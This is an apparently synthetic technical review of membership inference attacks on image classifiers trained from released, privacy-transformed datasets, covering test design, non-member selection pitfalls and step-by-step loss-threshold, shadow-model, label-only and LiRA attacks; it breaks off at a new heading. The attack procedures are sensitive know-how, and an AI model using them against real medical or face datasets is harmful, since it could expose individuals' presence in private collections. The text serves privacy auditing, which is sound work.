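# Membership inference attacks on released, privacy-transformed image datasets: what attack success rates show

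## Released image datasets and the membership question

Organisations that hold private images, such as hospitals, shops and city authorities, often want outsiders to train image classifiers on them without sharing the originals. They can instead release a transformed dataset, made by adding noise, encoding the pictures, condensing them or generating new ones that resemble them. To support the claim that the release protects privacy, the organisation or the researchers who designed the transformation then run a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given image was in the original dataset. The published result is usually that a classifier trained on the release is still useful, and that the attack on that classifier is right only about half the time, roughly the same as random guessing.

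In an early study, *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*, Zhang, He and Lee (2018) added random noise to a third of the pixels in each training photograph and trained a classifier on the noisy pictures. The noise reduced the share of images their attack correctly sorted into members and non-members from 80 to 90 percent to between 50 and 65 percent, depending on the class of image, while the classifier's own accuracy fell by no more than 5 percent. They described the attack's reduced accuracy as "close to random guessing", but 65 percent is above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also developed the attack using only clean images, although the classifier under attack had been trained on noisy ones. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) reported in *Privacy for Free* that condensing a dataset into a few synthetic images cut the attacker's advantage, its margin over random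 guessing, to zero.

### From the original images to the classifier

Dong and colleagues call the original dataset of private images T and the released dataset S, which the organisation computes from T. Someone then trains a classifier f on S. The attacker targets f and tries to determine whether a given image x was in T, rather than in S.

When a classifier is trained on a released, privacy-transformed dataset, the membership question is whether an image was in the private dataset behind the release. In ordinary membership inference the training set and the private set are the same, but here the classifier never trains on the private images. Anyone who downloads the release can see which images it contains, so a test that draws its "members" from the release doesn't measure leakage of the private data. Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues (2025), in *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*,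 tested this correctly by attacking a classifier trained only on generated images and asking about the real photographs behind the generator. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *SoK*, a survey of synthetic image generation. An organisation can release the generator, the synthetic images or the final classifier, and in each case the attacker asks about the original private data.

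Whoever trains the classifier f uses no data derived from T except S, so f cannot carry more information about T than S does. S can carry more than f, however, and someone with a copy of S can both train a similar classifier and study the released images directly. A failed attack on f therefore does not limit what an attacker could learn from S.

### Four families of transformation

The simplest transformations damage each picture before release by adding noise, blurring, cropping, flipping or blanking out patches. Classifiers tolerate a surprising amount of damage. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) took photographs of 15 kinds of animal, 416 pixels on a side, and blurred them with a filter whose standard deviation was 70 pixels, which left little beyond soft patches of colour. A network trained from scratch on the blurred pictures still named the animal correctly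 57 percent of the time, against 87 percent on the sharp ones and under 7 percent by chance. Blur also permanently destroys detail, which nobody can recover just by knowing the settings.

Keyed encodings are different, because the owner can reverse them. In *Secure-by-Disguise*, Rojas, He and colleagues (2026) cut microscope images of breast tissue into small blocks and multiplied each block by a secret random matrix. Each block position had its own matrix, which was reused for every image. People cannot make sense of the encoded images, but a network can still learn from them. The matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve distances, and two images whose blocks were alike before the encoding are just as alike after it. Classifiers trained on the originals had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 0.92 and 0.97, and the encoding lowered them by about 10 percent.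 Another scheme in the same comparison, NeuraCrypt, uses a private encoder that turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers for a later network to train on.

Looking scrambled is weak evidence of privacy. Ranke and colleagues note that the usual measures of visual scrambling do not establish resistance to membership inference. They also found that a network can exploit the regularities of a fixed key. Their network put shuffled pieces of encoded pictures back in order when the key was the same as in training, but its performance fell towards chance when they changed the key. Rojas and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the tissue images, which is a separate question from whether one could tell who was in the set.

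Dataset condensation removes the one-to-one link between original and released images. In the version that Dong and colleagues analyse most closely, an optimiser adjusts the pixels of a few synthetic images until their average features, as computed by many randomly initialised networks, match those of the real images. Thousands of real horse photographs can therefore contribute to a single released "horse". Fifty synthetic images per class are enough to train a small network to over 60 percent accuracy on ten classes of everyday objects. The optimiser can start from random noise or from real photographs in the original dataset T, and a synthetic image that began as someone's photograph could still reveal that the photograph was in T.

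The newest approach is to generate synthetic images. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, encoded each real chest scan slice as 512 numbers and estimated how those numbers are distributed among slices with and without a blood clot in the lung. They drew new sets of numbers from the two distributions, discarded any too close to a real slice, and decoded the rest into 38,000 new images. A classifier trained on these reached a diagnostic AUC of 0.862 on real scans, against 0.872 for one trained on real data. (AUC is the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, and 0.5 is chance.) A search for direct copies of real scans found none. The researchers call the method "privacy-aware" and distinguish this from a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which provably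 limits how much any one record can change the output.

Resmini and colleagues instead adapted Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to each private dataset, then used a classifier trained on the real images to label the generated ones. Private information can therefore reach S through the labels as well as the images. Across ten datasets, the attack's AUC was on average 5.49 points lower than against classifiers trained on real images, but this reduction alone does not show that the attack fell to chance.

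### When membership is a secret

Dong and colleagues give the example of a shop that trains a model on its customers' faces. Anyone who learns that a face was in the dataset learns that the person visited the shop. The disclosure is more serious with medical images. If every scan in a collection comes from patients with one disease, confirming that a person's scan belongs to it amounts to a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts such an inference as a breach of confidentiality. It also cites the argument that a model open to these attacks is more likely to count as personal data under European data protection law.

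Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that the threat is serious. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, they argue that an attacker can learn a confidential fact about someone for certain only if the dataset covers the whole population, because otherwise a person outside it might match everything the attacker knows about the target. But if the dataset does cover the whole population, as a census does, everyone is a member, so confirming someone's membership tells the attacker nothing new.

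The argument seems right for tables of attributes, but it is harder to apply to photographs, since strangers rarely share one. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't cover cases where being in the dataset is itself the secret, such as the records of an addiction programme. With images, the attack tests whether a particular picture is a member, and an attacker who already has the exact scan will often know whose it is and what it shows. An attacker who has only a different photograph of the same person is, strictly speaking, testing a non-member.

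Membership in some datasets is public from the start. Everyone with a national identity card has a photograph in the card office's archive, so confirming that a person is in it reveals nothing new. The private information is what the face looks like. An organisation that releases a transformed version of such an archive and reports a 50 percent success rate for membership inference has tested for a harm that could not occur. It needs to know whether anyone can reconstruct the pictures.

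### Why members and non-members score differently

Training adjusts a classifier f to lower its loss on the training images. For an image x with correct class y, the usual loss is −log f(x)_y, where f(x)_y is the probability f assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 gives about 0.51. Because of training, f tends to assign higher probabilities to the correct class for training images than for new images of the same kind, and an attacker who can query f can look for this difference. The gap between performance on training images and on unseen ones is the standard measure of overfitting.

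According to Hu and colleagues, Homer and colleagues had already shown that published statistics about a set of genomes can reveal that a particular person is in the set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the question of membership to classifiers. Their attacker trains "shadow models", knowing which records were used in training, to learn how models score members and non-members.

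Their results track overfitting closely. A model trained on census records scored 84.8 percent on its training data and 84.2 percent on new data, and 50.3 percent of the records that the attack labelled as members really were members. A model trained to sort shoppers into 100 types scored 99.9 percent and 65.9 percent, and the attack's precision was 93.5 percent. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) then analysed this link formally. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) shows that closing the gap between training and test accuracy can make a model much less accurate. Its experiment started with a classifier that had 99.97 percent training accuracy and 87.91 percent test accuracy. Very strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters, lowered these figures to 60.35 and 59.71 percent. The attack's AUC fell to 0.50, but few people would want a model with such low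 accuracy.

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that training on randomly altered copies of the images can cut the number of members an attack correctly identifies by a factor of up to 100, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure, as well as overfitting, affect how vulnerable it is to membership inference. They compared models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on the same shopping data. The Google model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than one of the Amazon models (34 points versus 50), but the attack's median precision was higher against the Google model (94 percent versus 84).

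In the chain from T to S to f, the model f is trained on S, so an original image x gets an unusually low loss only to the extent that S contains something specific to x and f learns it. With light noise, S holds a near copy of x, and f may fit x almost as well as if it had trained on the original. With condensation, the influence of x is spread over a few synthetic images along with that of thousands of others. An attack on f can also fail because f was well regularised, regardless of the transformation.

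### CIFAR-10 and the 50 percent mark

Most of these tests use CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The images are in colour, 32 by 32 pixels, and fall into ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Ranke and colleagues report that the designers of five image-transforming schemes all measured usefulness on CIFAR-10. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy testing, also uses it as its image example.

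The 50 percent baseline comes from how testers pick the images. Shokri and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing, or always answering "member", is right half the time. The baseline changes with the proportion of members. If a tester counted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as members and the 10,000 test images as non-members, always answering "member" would be right 83 percent of the time.

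CIFAR-10 is convenient because nobody's privacy depends on it, but it is a poor stand-in for many private collections. It has 5,000 training images in each class, and Shokri and colleagues found that attacks generally get weaker as a class gets more training data. The number of classes also matters. When they trained on about 250 images per class from CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the attack's median precision was 78 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 97 percent with about 295 images per class. Data from a hospital with forty rare conditions and a few dozen scans of each would probably behave more like CIFAR-100.

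## Choosing the attacker, the members and the non-members

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide what the attacker can see, what the attacker already has, which images count as members and where the non-members come from. Each choice can change the success rate by tens of points, and several wrong choices move it towards 50 percent.

### What the attacker can see

The weakest attacker sees only the class label that f assigns to an image. This label still reveals something about membership, because f is right more often on images it trained on. In *Membership Inference Attack in Face of Data Transformations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images until it was 99 percent accurate on them and 69 percent accurate on new ones. An attacker who says "member" whenever the label is correct should correctly identify 99 percent of members and 31 percent of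 non-members, or 65 percent overall. The measured accuracy was 65.6 percent.

Attackers usually do better when they can see the confidence scores, the probabilities that f gives to each class. On the same classifier, an attack that called every image with a low loss a member was right 80.5 percent of the time. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, note that an owner can easily stop such attacks by returning only the label. But an attacker who sees only labels can still measure how far an image has to change before its label flips, which helps identify members because training images tend to lie farther from the boundary between classes. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against MemGuard, a defence that distorts the confidence scores without changing the classifier's accuracy. The success rate of an attack that thresholds the confidence score fell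 from 78.3 to 50.0 percent, while that of the label-flipping attack stayed at about 77 percent. A tester who ran only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that MemGuard gave perfect privacy.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that access to the weights of f sometimes brings marginal gains, because the final loss on an image is already the best single sign of membership. Access to the released images S matters more. S can give away more than f does, so a test that only lets the attacker query f understates what an attacker can do. The threat model should include S, and the attack should use it. In the condensation study by Dong and colleagues, the threat model let the attacker see the intermediate computations behind f, but the attack used only f.

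The attacker should also know how the transformation works. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) requires attacks to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence fully and adjusts to it. The gain from adapting varies. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) questioned the protection that comes from training on randomly altered copies, using an attack that judges a set of altered copies together. When Chen and colleagues tried that attack on a classifier trained with such copies, it was right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the plain loss threshold. The improvement is small, but the attack takes little effort to try.

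If the encoding uses a key, evaluators also need to decide whether the attacker has it. The classifier f has learned from encoded pictures, so an attacker who feeds it plain photographs will probably score near 50 percent whatever S contains. The attacker should be assumed to know the encoding method, as in cryptography. Access to the key is harder to settle, but a new picture must be encoded before f can classify it, so the key (or a service that applies it) must be in regular use somewhere. It seems sensible to run the attack with and without the key and report both results.

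### What the attacker holds

Standard tests give the attacker the exact original image. Chen and colleagues object that a real attacker may have only a copy that a website has shrunk or recompressed, and they propose to count such a copy as a member too, as long as it still shows the same thing. In their experiments, the loss-threshold attack was right 80.5 percent of the time with the original images, 74.1 percent after moderate JPEG compression and 52.0 percent after the heaviest compression.

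Some of that drop comes from the attack rather than the copy. Compression raises the loss of every image, so a threshold set on clean images no longer separates members from non-members. When Chen and colleagues compressed the images they used to set the threshold, the success rate under the heaviest compression rose to 56.7 percent. Their other method searches for the smallest change to the copy that brings its loss back down, assuming that a member needs a smaller change. For images rotated by up to 30 degrees, it raised the success rate from 59.0 to 77.1 percent.

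The released-dataset setting reverses this, since the attacker may have the original while f has seen only a transformed version. The same adjustment applies, and a tester who sets the threshold on untransformed data may likewise underestimate the privacy risk. For a privacy claim, the exact original is the right default because someone, such as the hospital's former contractor or the patient's relative, may well have it. Copies are also worth testing.

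The attacker also needs similar images, to learn how f treats images it has and hasn't seen. Researchers disagree about how similar they must be. *Membership-Doctor* (2022), a comparison of nine attacks and six defences, found that shadow models need neither the same architecture as the target nor data from the same distribution. The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues cites evidence that mismatched data produce many false positives. Both can be true, because an attack can be accurate on average and still be unreliable about any one person.

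Nearly all practical attacks use about as many similar records as the private dataset holds, or twice as many. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) proves that this can be far too few. It studies a simple release in which an organisation holds n records, each a list of d numbers, and publishes their average plus random noise of size ρ relative to the natural spread of the data. An attacker who knows the population perfectly can succeed once d reaches roughly n + n²ρ², but one who has to learn about the population from samples needs at least roughly n + n²ρ² samples. With 10,000 records and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million samples, a hundred times the size of the private dataset, though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

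The kind of knowledge the attacker has also matters. In the same example, about 100 samples are enough if the attacker already knows how the numbers vary together. Images and neural networks are much more complicated than noisy averages, so these figures don't carry over to them, but the warning still applies. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate the risk where information about the population is easy to get. Chest X-rays are one such case, because large public collections of them exist.

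### Who counts as a member

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, set out the standard way to create members and non-members. For a released dataset it runs as follows:

1. Fix a universe U of images. Carlini and colleagues use the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
2. Toss a fair coin for every image in U. The images that come up heads form the original dataset T.
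3. Run the whole release on T to produce S, and train f on S.
4. Show the attacker every image in U, without the coin results, and collect a guess of "member" or "non-member" for each.
5. Divide the number of right guesses by the size of U. This is the attack success rate, and the attack advantage is 2 × (success rate − 50 percent).

The coin flip makes membership independent of everything else about an image, so the attacker can learn it only from the release. Running the whole release in step 3 means repeating every computation that uses private data, including training any generator or labelling classifier. If the tester instead trains the generator once on all of U and reuses it, the non-members also influence S. They then look more like members, and the attack's success rate moves towards 50 percent for a reason unrelated to privacy.

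Duplicate images and multiple images of one person can spoil the coin toss that decides membership. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that some CIFAR-10 images have an identical copy in the training set. If one copy is in T and the other is out, no attacker can tell which is which, so the membership question is ill-defined. If a patient has six scans and the secret is whether the patient took part, the tester should toss one coin per patient.

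In a single run, each image is randomly assigned to be either a member or a non-member. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models on different halves of the data, with each image a member for exactly 128 of them. This lets the tester distinguish images that are easy for f regardless of membership from those that are easy because they were in T. If a release takes days to compute, 256 runs may be impractical, and a tester who makes only a few should say so.

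The protocol also halves the dataset, so an organisation with 50,000 images would test a release built from about 25,000. Attacks tend to get stronger on smaller datasets, so the test probably overstates the leakage somewhat, which is safer for a privacy claim than understating it.

A common mistake is to score guesses only on the images that survived into S, plus an equal number that did not. For example, a release could consist of 500 images picked at random from the 25,000 in T and published unchanged. An attacker who recognises all 500 is right every time on a test made of those 500 and 500 others. On the full universe, the same attacker identifies 500 of 25,000 members, or 2 percent, and cannot tell the other members from non-members. If the attacker labels every unrecognised image a non-member, the advantage is 2 percent and the success rate is 51 percent.

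Both numbers are correct, but the first covers only published images, whose membership is already known. The second measures how well someone can tell who was in T among everybody who might have been. Comparing one transformation's score on the full universe with another's score on survivors makes no sense, and Carlini and colleagues found this mistake in the baseline of the condensation study. An average over the universe, such as the 51 percent, will always hide the exposure of the 500 people whose pictures are now public.

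### Where the non-members come from

Testers often cannot assign images to the member and non-member groups at random, because the release already exists and used every image the organisation had. They then take non-members from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a later year. Many published tests have gone wrong at this step. If the two groups differ in any visible way, an attacker can succeed by detecting that difference, without learning anything from f.

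*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested "blind" guessers, which never query the model under attack, on eight published sets of members and non-members for large language and image models. On all eight, the blind guesser beat the best reported attack. One set used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. A simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. The best reported attack identified 43.2 percent at the same false-positive rate.

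Careful matching still left differences between members and non-members in one set of captioned web images. Its creators had filtered both groups by the same quality score and trained a classifier to remove obvious differences. But they had machine-translated the non-members' captions, so stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces appeared mostly among members. Using such text fragments, Das and colleagues identified 8.9 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 2.5 percent for the best membership inference attack.

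The images alone can also reveal membership. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, trained an ordinary image classifier to separate members from non-members of several image generators' training sets, without access to the generators. When members came from one collection of face photographs and non-members from another, as in earlier research, the classifier flagged 99.3 percent of members and 0.9 percent of non-members among images it had not trained on. The best attack flagged 95.2 and 1.2 percent. When Liang and You took both groups from the same source and used generators that had seen each image only once, attacks based on the generator's loss fell to about chance. Some of that drop came from the lighter training rather than the better choice of non-members. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership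 Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, also criticize later studies for drawing non-members from an unrelated dataset.

The blind check is cheap enough to include in every test:

- Set aside part of the members and non-members.
- Train a classifier on the rest to tell them apart from the images alone.
- Score it on the part set aside, where it should be right about half the time.

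The classifier has to be strong enough to detect differences between the member and non-member datasets. For one pair of datasets, Liang and You first used a linear classifier on compressed representations of the images. It flagged 61 percent of members and 44 percent of non-members, and they judged the difference between the datasets minor. Their blind image classifier then flagged 88 percent of the same members and 16 percent of the same non-members.

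Differences of this kind usually inflate the success rate, which makes a release look worse than it is, but they can also lower it. Suppose the non-members come from a newer scanner whose sharper pictures are easier to classify. Their loss will be low for that reason, the members' loss will be low because they influenced S, and a loss threshold may not separate the two groups. A 50 percent result with ill-matched groups therefore means very little. If the blind classifier does much better than the attack, this shows only that the attack did not use obvious differences between the groups.

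Das and colleagues recommend splitting one collection at random into members and non-members and applying the same filter to both. If the organisation discards blurred scans before computing S, it should discard them from the non-members too. For a release that already exists, this is possible only if the organisation held back a random portion of the images before computing S.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

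All these recommendations favour a well-equipped attacker. Jebreel and colleagues think researchers have gone too far in this. They reviewed 13 influential attacks on classifiers, covering 61 attack–dataset pairs, and checked whether each met five conditions they consider necessary for a genuine threat.

| Condition | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership can disclose something sensitive | The data cover a whole population, confidential values are unique, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its population |
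| The classifier is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data exceeds accuracy on new data by at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| The classifier is competitive | Accuracy within 5 percent of the best published | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| The inference is reliable | Some members found with almost no false alarms, and at least 95 percent precision when 10 percent of candidates are members | 16 of 61 pairs |
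| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, a fairly simple decision rule and a limited number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met the last four conditions together. An attack on handwritten digits came closest, meeting every condition except the limit on computation, since it needed 50 extra models. It identified a single member. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice, and that organisations which reduce their models' accuracy to prevent it often gain nothing. They advise an owner to check first whether the data could disclose anything sensitive, and to add protection only if it could.

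Jebreel and Sánchez support this with an experiment that uses a strong attacker. They ran LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which compares an image's score with its scores under shadow models trained with and without it, and they allowed 256 shadow models. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in the usual way for research, LiRA found 10.3 percent of members while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members. Measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7 percent, and starting from a network already trained on other images cut it to 0.5 percent. With these changes, the classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 97.0 percent. When they also made the attacker set the threshold without knowing the target's members, and assumed that only one candidate in ten was a member, many of the remaining "member" verdicts were wrong.

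This is good evidence that experiments on poorly trained classifiers have exaggerated the danger. But some of the review's thresholds are open to question. It rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, even though a small image classifier takes very little computing to train. Its test for overfitting also misses a lot. The first classifier in the LiRA experiment passes because the gap between training and new images was only 6.3 points, yet its average loss on new images was 71 times its loss on training images, and it leaked the most of the three.

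An organisation that runs its own classifier can withdraw it or restrict its outputs when a better attack appears. It cannot recall a dataset once outsiders have copies, so the release has to withstand future attackers using methods that nobody has published yet. Carlini and colleagues warn that privacy failures are hard to detect and can be catastrophic when someone exploits them. Testers therefore use the strongest attacker they can build as a stand-in for the unknown ones. If a strong attacker fails, weaker attackers with the same access will probably fail too, but a strong attacker may succeed where a weak one fails. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that even the strongest known attack gives only a lower limit on the leakage.

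Earlier tests support this caution. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences whose designers had reported good protection. They adapted their attacks to each defence, aimed them at stand-ins for the most exposed images, and measured about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had shown. Part of the increase comes from measuring the worst cases instead of the average, so it doesn't mean that the typical image was ten times less safe.

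Jebreel and colleagues' argument is stronger when an owner is deciding whether to sacrifice accuracy in a classifier that only the owner trains and runs. Their review covers that case and leaves generative models to future work. Once S is released, an outsider can train the classifier instead. The owner in the review avoids overfitting because overfitted classifiers work badly on new images. An outsider who wants to know who was in T doesn't have that reason to avoid it, and can train f for as long as it takes to fit every quirk of the released images.

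## Mounting the attack on a classifier trained on released images

The tester has a classifier f and a set of original images with their correct classes, and must guess whether each image is a member. Every attack below gives each image a score, where a high score suggests membership, and compares it with a cut-off. The attacks differ mainly in how much they adjust for the individual image. The simplest takes minutes to run, while the strongest needs dozens or hundreds of extra classifiers. When f is trained on a release, each extra classifier must be trained on its own separate release.

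### One cut-off for every image

The loss-threshold attack has three steps:

1. Query f with the image x and read off p, the probability of the correct class y.
2. Compute the loss, −log p.
3. Guess "member" if the loss is below a cut-off τ, which is the same for every image.

The attacker only has to choose τ. If the attacker has images known not to be members, they can set τ so that, say, 5 percent of those images have a loss below it. Otherwise, the attacker trains a shadow model, finds the τ that best separates its members from its non-members, and uses that value on f. *Membership-Doctor* also covers versions that set a separate τ for each class or replace the loss with the entropy of f's output, which measures how widely f spreads its probability over the classes.

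An attack that uses a single loss cut-off can be nearly useless for picking out members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92 percent accurate on new images. The attack was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of having found a member. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack was good at spotting non-members because f rarely does very badly on an image it trained on.

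A low loss can be misleading because images differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss under models that had trained on it and models that had not. Some images had a low loss either way, while others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them. An ordinary picture of a truck can easily have a lower loss as a non-member than a strange picture has as a member. A condensed release probably makes this worse, because its few synthetic images teach f what a typical horse looks like, and a typical horse then gets a low loss whether or not it was in T.

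### A second classifier that recognises members

The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues replaces the hand-picked cut-off with a trained one:

1. Collect images that resemble the private ones, and split them at random into a training half and a held-out half.
2. Train a shadow model on the training half, imitating f as closely as possible.
3. Feed both halves to the shadow model. Record its output probabilities for each image, with the label "member" for the training half and "non-member" for the rest.
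4. Repeat with new splits, pool the records, and train an attack classifier to predict the label from the probabilities.
5. Query f with x and give the output to the attack classifier.

The attack classifier can be small, like the three-layer one in *Membership-Doctor*, and its inputs matter more than its size. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 95.3 percent when it received the target model's probabilities in class order and 97.5 percent when they were sorted from largest to smallest. The best version also received one bit recording whether the target model had classified the image correctly. On CIFAR-10, this version averaged 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for an attacker who only checks whether the predicted label is correct.

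Those classifiers were badly overfitted, though, with perfect accuracy on their training images and about 69 percent on new CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and colleagues tried the shadow-model attack on better-trained classifiers and found little benefit. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6 percent, against 59.4 percent for the plain loss threshold, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than the threshold. The attack classifier learns what members look like in general, but doesn't account for how models usually respond to this particular x.

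### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker who gets only a class label from f learns one bit per query, so the way to learn more is to query altered copies of the same image. Aerni and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Make 18 copies of x, by flipping it or not and shifting it by four pixels or not at all along each axis.
2. Query f with each copy and write down 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
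3. Do the same with shadow models that did or did not train on x, and fit a logistic regression that predicts membership from the 18 bits.
4. Apply the regression to the bits from f, and use its output as the score.

A classifier tends to keep predicting the right label under larger changes to an image if it trained on that image, especially if it also trained on flipped and shifted copies. In *Membership-Doctor*, measuring how far x has to change before its label changes was right 94.0 percent of the time on CIFAR-100. That is ten points better than checking the label of the unaltered image, but it takes many more queries.

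Label-only attacks are often weaker than attacks on the full scores, but the MemGuard results showed that they are worth running as well. Aerni and colleagues ran the 18-copy attack against another defence, which randomises confidence scores, and it found almost three times as many members as the standard score-based attack.

### LiRA: comparing an image with itself

Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA in the same paper as the 1,024 models. It accounts for each image's difficulty by judging the image against shadow models trained with and without it. LiRA then compares how likely the target model's output is if the image was in the training data with how likely it is if the image was not. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this design because it shows that, among all tests with a given false positive rate, a cut-off on the ratio of these two likelihoods finds the most true positives.

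The score itself needs some care. Probabilities for the correct class crowd together just below 1, and the loss has a long tail, so neither follows a bell curve. LiRA uses the logit instead:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

If a model assigns probability p to an image's correct class, the image's score is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, 2.2 when p is 0.9, 4.6 when p is 0.99 and 6.9 when p is 0.999. The scores of one image across many models approximately follow a normal distribution, which the attacker can describe with a mean and a variance. When p is so close to 1 that 1 − p rounds to zero, Carlini and colleagues compute log p minus the log of the sum of the other classes' probabilities, which is mathematically identical but avoids the rounding error.

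The online version runs like this:

1. Train N shadow models on random halves of a pool of images, arranged so that every image is in the training set of exactly N/2 of them.
2. For the image x, collect φ from the N/2 "in" models and compute the mean μ_in and variance σ²_in. Do the same for the "out" models to get μ_out and σ²_out.
3. Query f with x and compute the observed score φ_obs.
4. Compute Λ, the density of the "in" Gaussian at φ_obs divided by the density of the "out" Gaussian at φ_obs.
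5. Guess "member" if Λ exceeds a cut-off.

The same N models serve for every image in the pool. If a new candidate turns up later, however, the attacker has to train more models that include it. The offline version avoids this by training only "out" models, in advance, and asking how surprising the observed score would be for a non-member:

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ_obs], where Z is normal with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out

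A value close to 1 means that non-members almost never score so high.

#### One image, with invented numbers

Suppose the image is a photograph of a boat on a trailer, labelled "ship", and its surroundings make it hard to classify. The shadow models that didn't train on it have logits with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so a typical one gives "ship" a probability of about 0.38. The shadow models that did train on it have logits with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so a typical one gives "ship" a probability of about 0.82. The classifier under attack gives "ship" a probability of 0.80.

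The loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22. If the global cut-off is 0.10, the loss-threshold attack calls the boat a non-member.

For LiRA, φ_obs is log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. This is 0.14 standard deviations below the "in" mean, where the "in" density is 0.494, and 1.89 standard deviations above the "out" mean, where the "out" density is 0.067. The score is therefore about 7.3 times as likely if the boat was a member (a likelihood ratio of 0.494/0.067). With equal numbers of members and non-members, a cut-off of 1 gives the highest success rate, so the attack guesses "member". The offline version also points to membership, since a non-member would score this high only 3 percent of the time.

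Suppose f gives an easy image, such as a ship on open water, a confidence of 0.99. The loss threshold classifies it as a member. If its "in" and "out" logits have means of 4.7 and 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so LiRA has no useful evidence either way.

#### What the extra work buys

Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on the same classifiers, with 256 shadow models for each attack that needs them.

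| Attack | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, CIFAR-100 | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and attack classifier | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA, online | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, success rates alone understate LiRA's advantage over the loss threshold. LiRA's success rate is about four points higher, but with one false alarm allowed per thousand non-members, it finds one member in twelve and the loss threshold finds none. Carlini and colleagues added the parts of LiRA one at a time. Setting a threshold for each image raised the share of members found from 0 to 1.7 percent, switching to the logit scale raised it to 1.9 percent, fitting Gaussians to 5.6 percent, and querying flipped and shifted copies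 to 8.4 percent.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" found little benefit from using more than 64 shadow models for LiRA, and with fewer than 64 it recommends estimating one variance for all images instead of one for each. Attacking a release that leaks only a little may take far more. If the two Gaussians for an image have the same standard deviation σ and their means are Δ apart, the best possible success rate on that image is Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of a quarter of σ gives 55 percent. But the attacker estimates each mean from N/2 scores, so the estimated gap has a standard error of 2σ/√N, which for 64 models is also a quarter of σ. With an error as large as the gap itself, the estimated gap will have the wrong sign for some images. It takes about 1,600 models to cut the error to a twentieth of σ. So a LiRA result of 51 percent from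 a handful of shadow models could mean that the release has a small leak and the attacker had too few models to exploit it.

### RMIA and other attacks since LiRA

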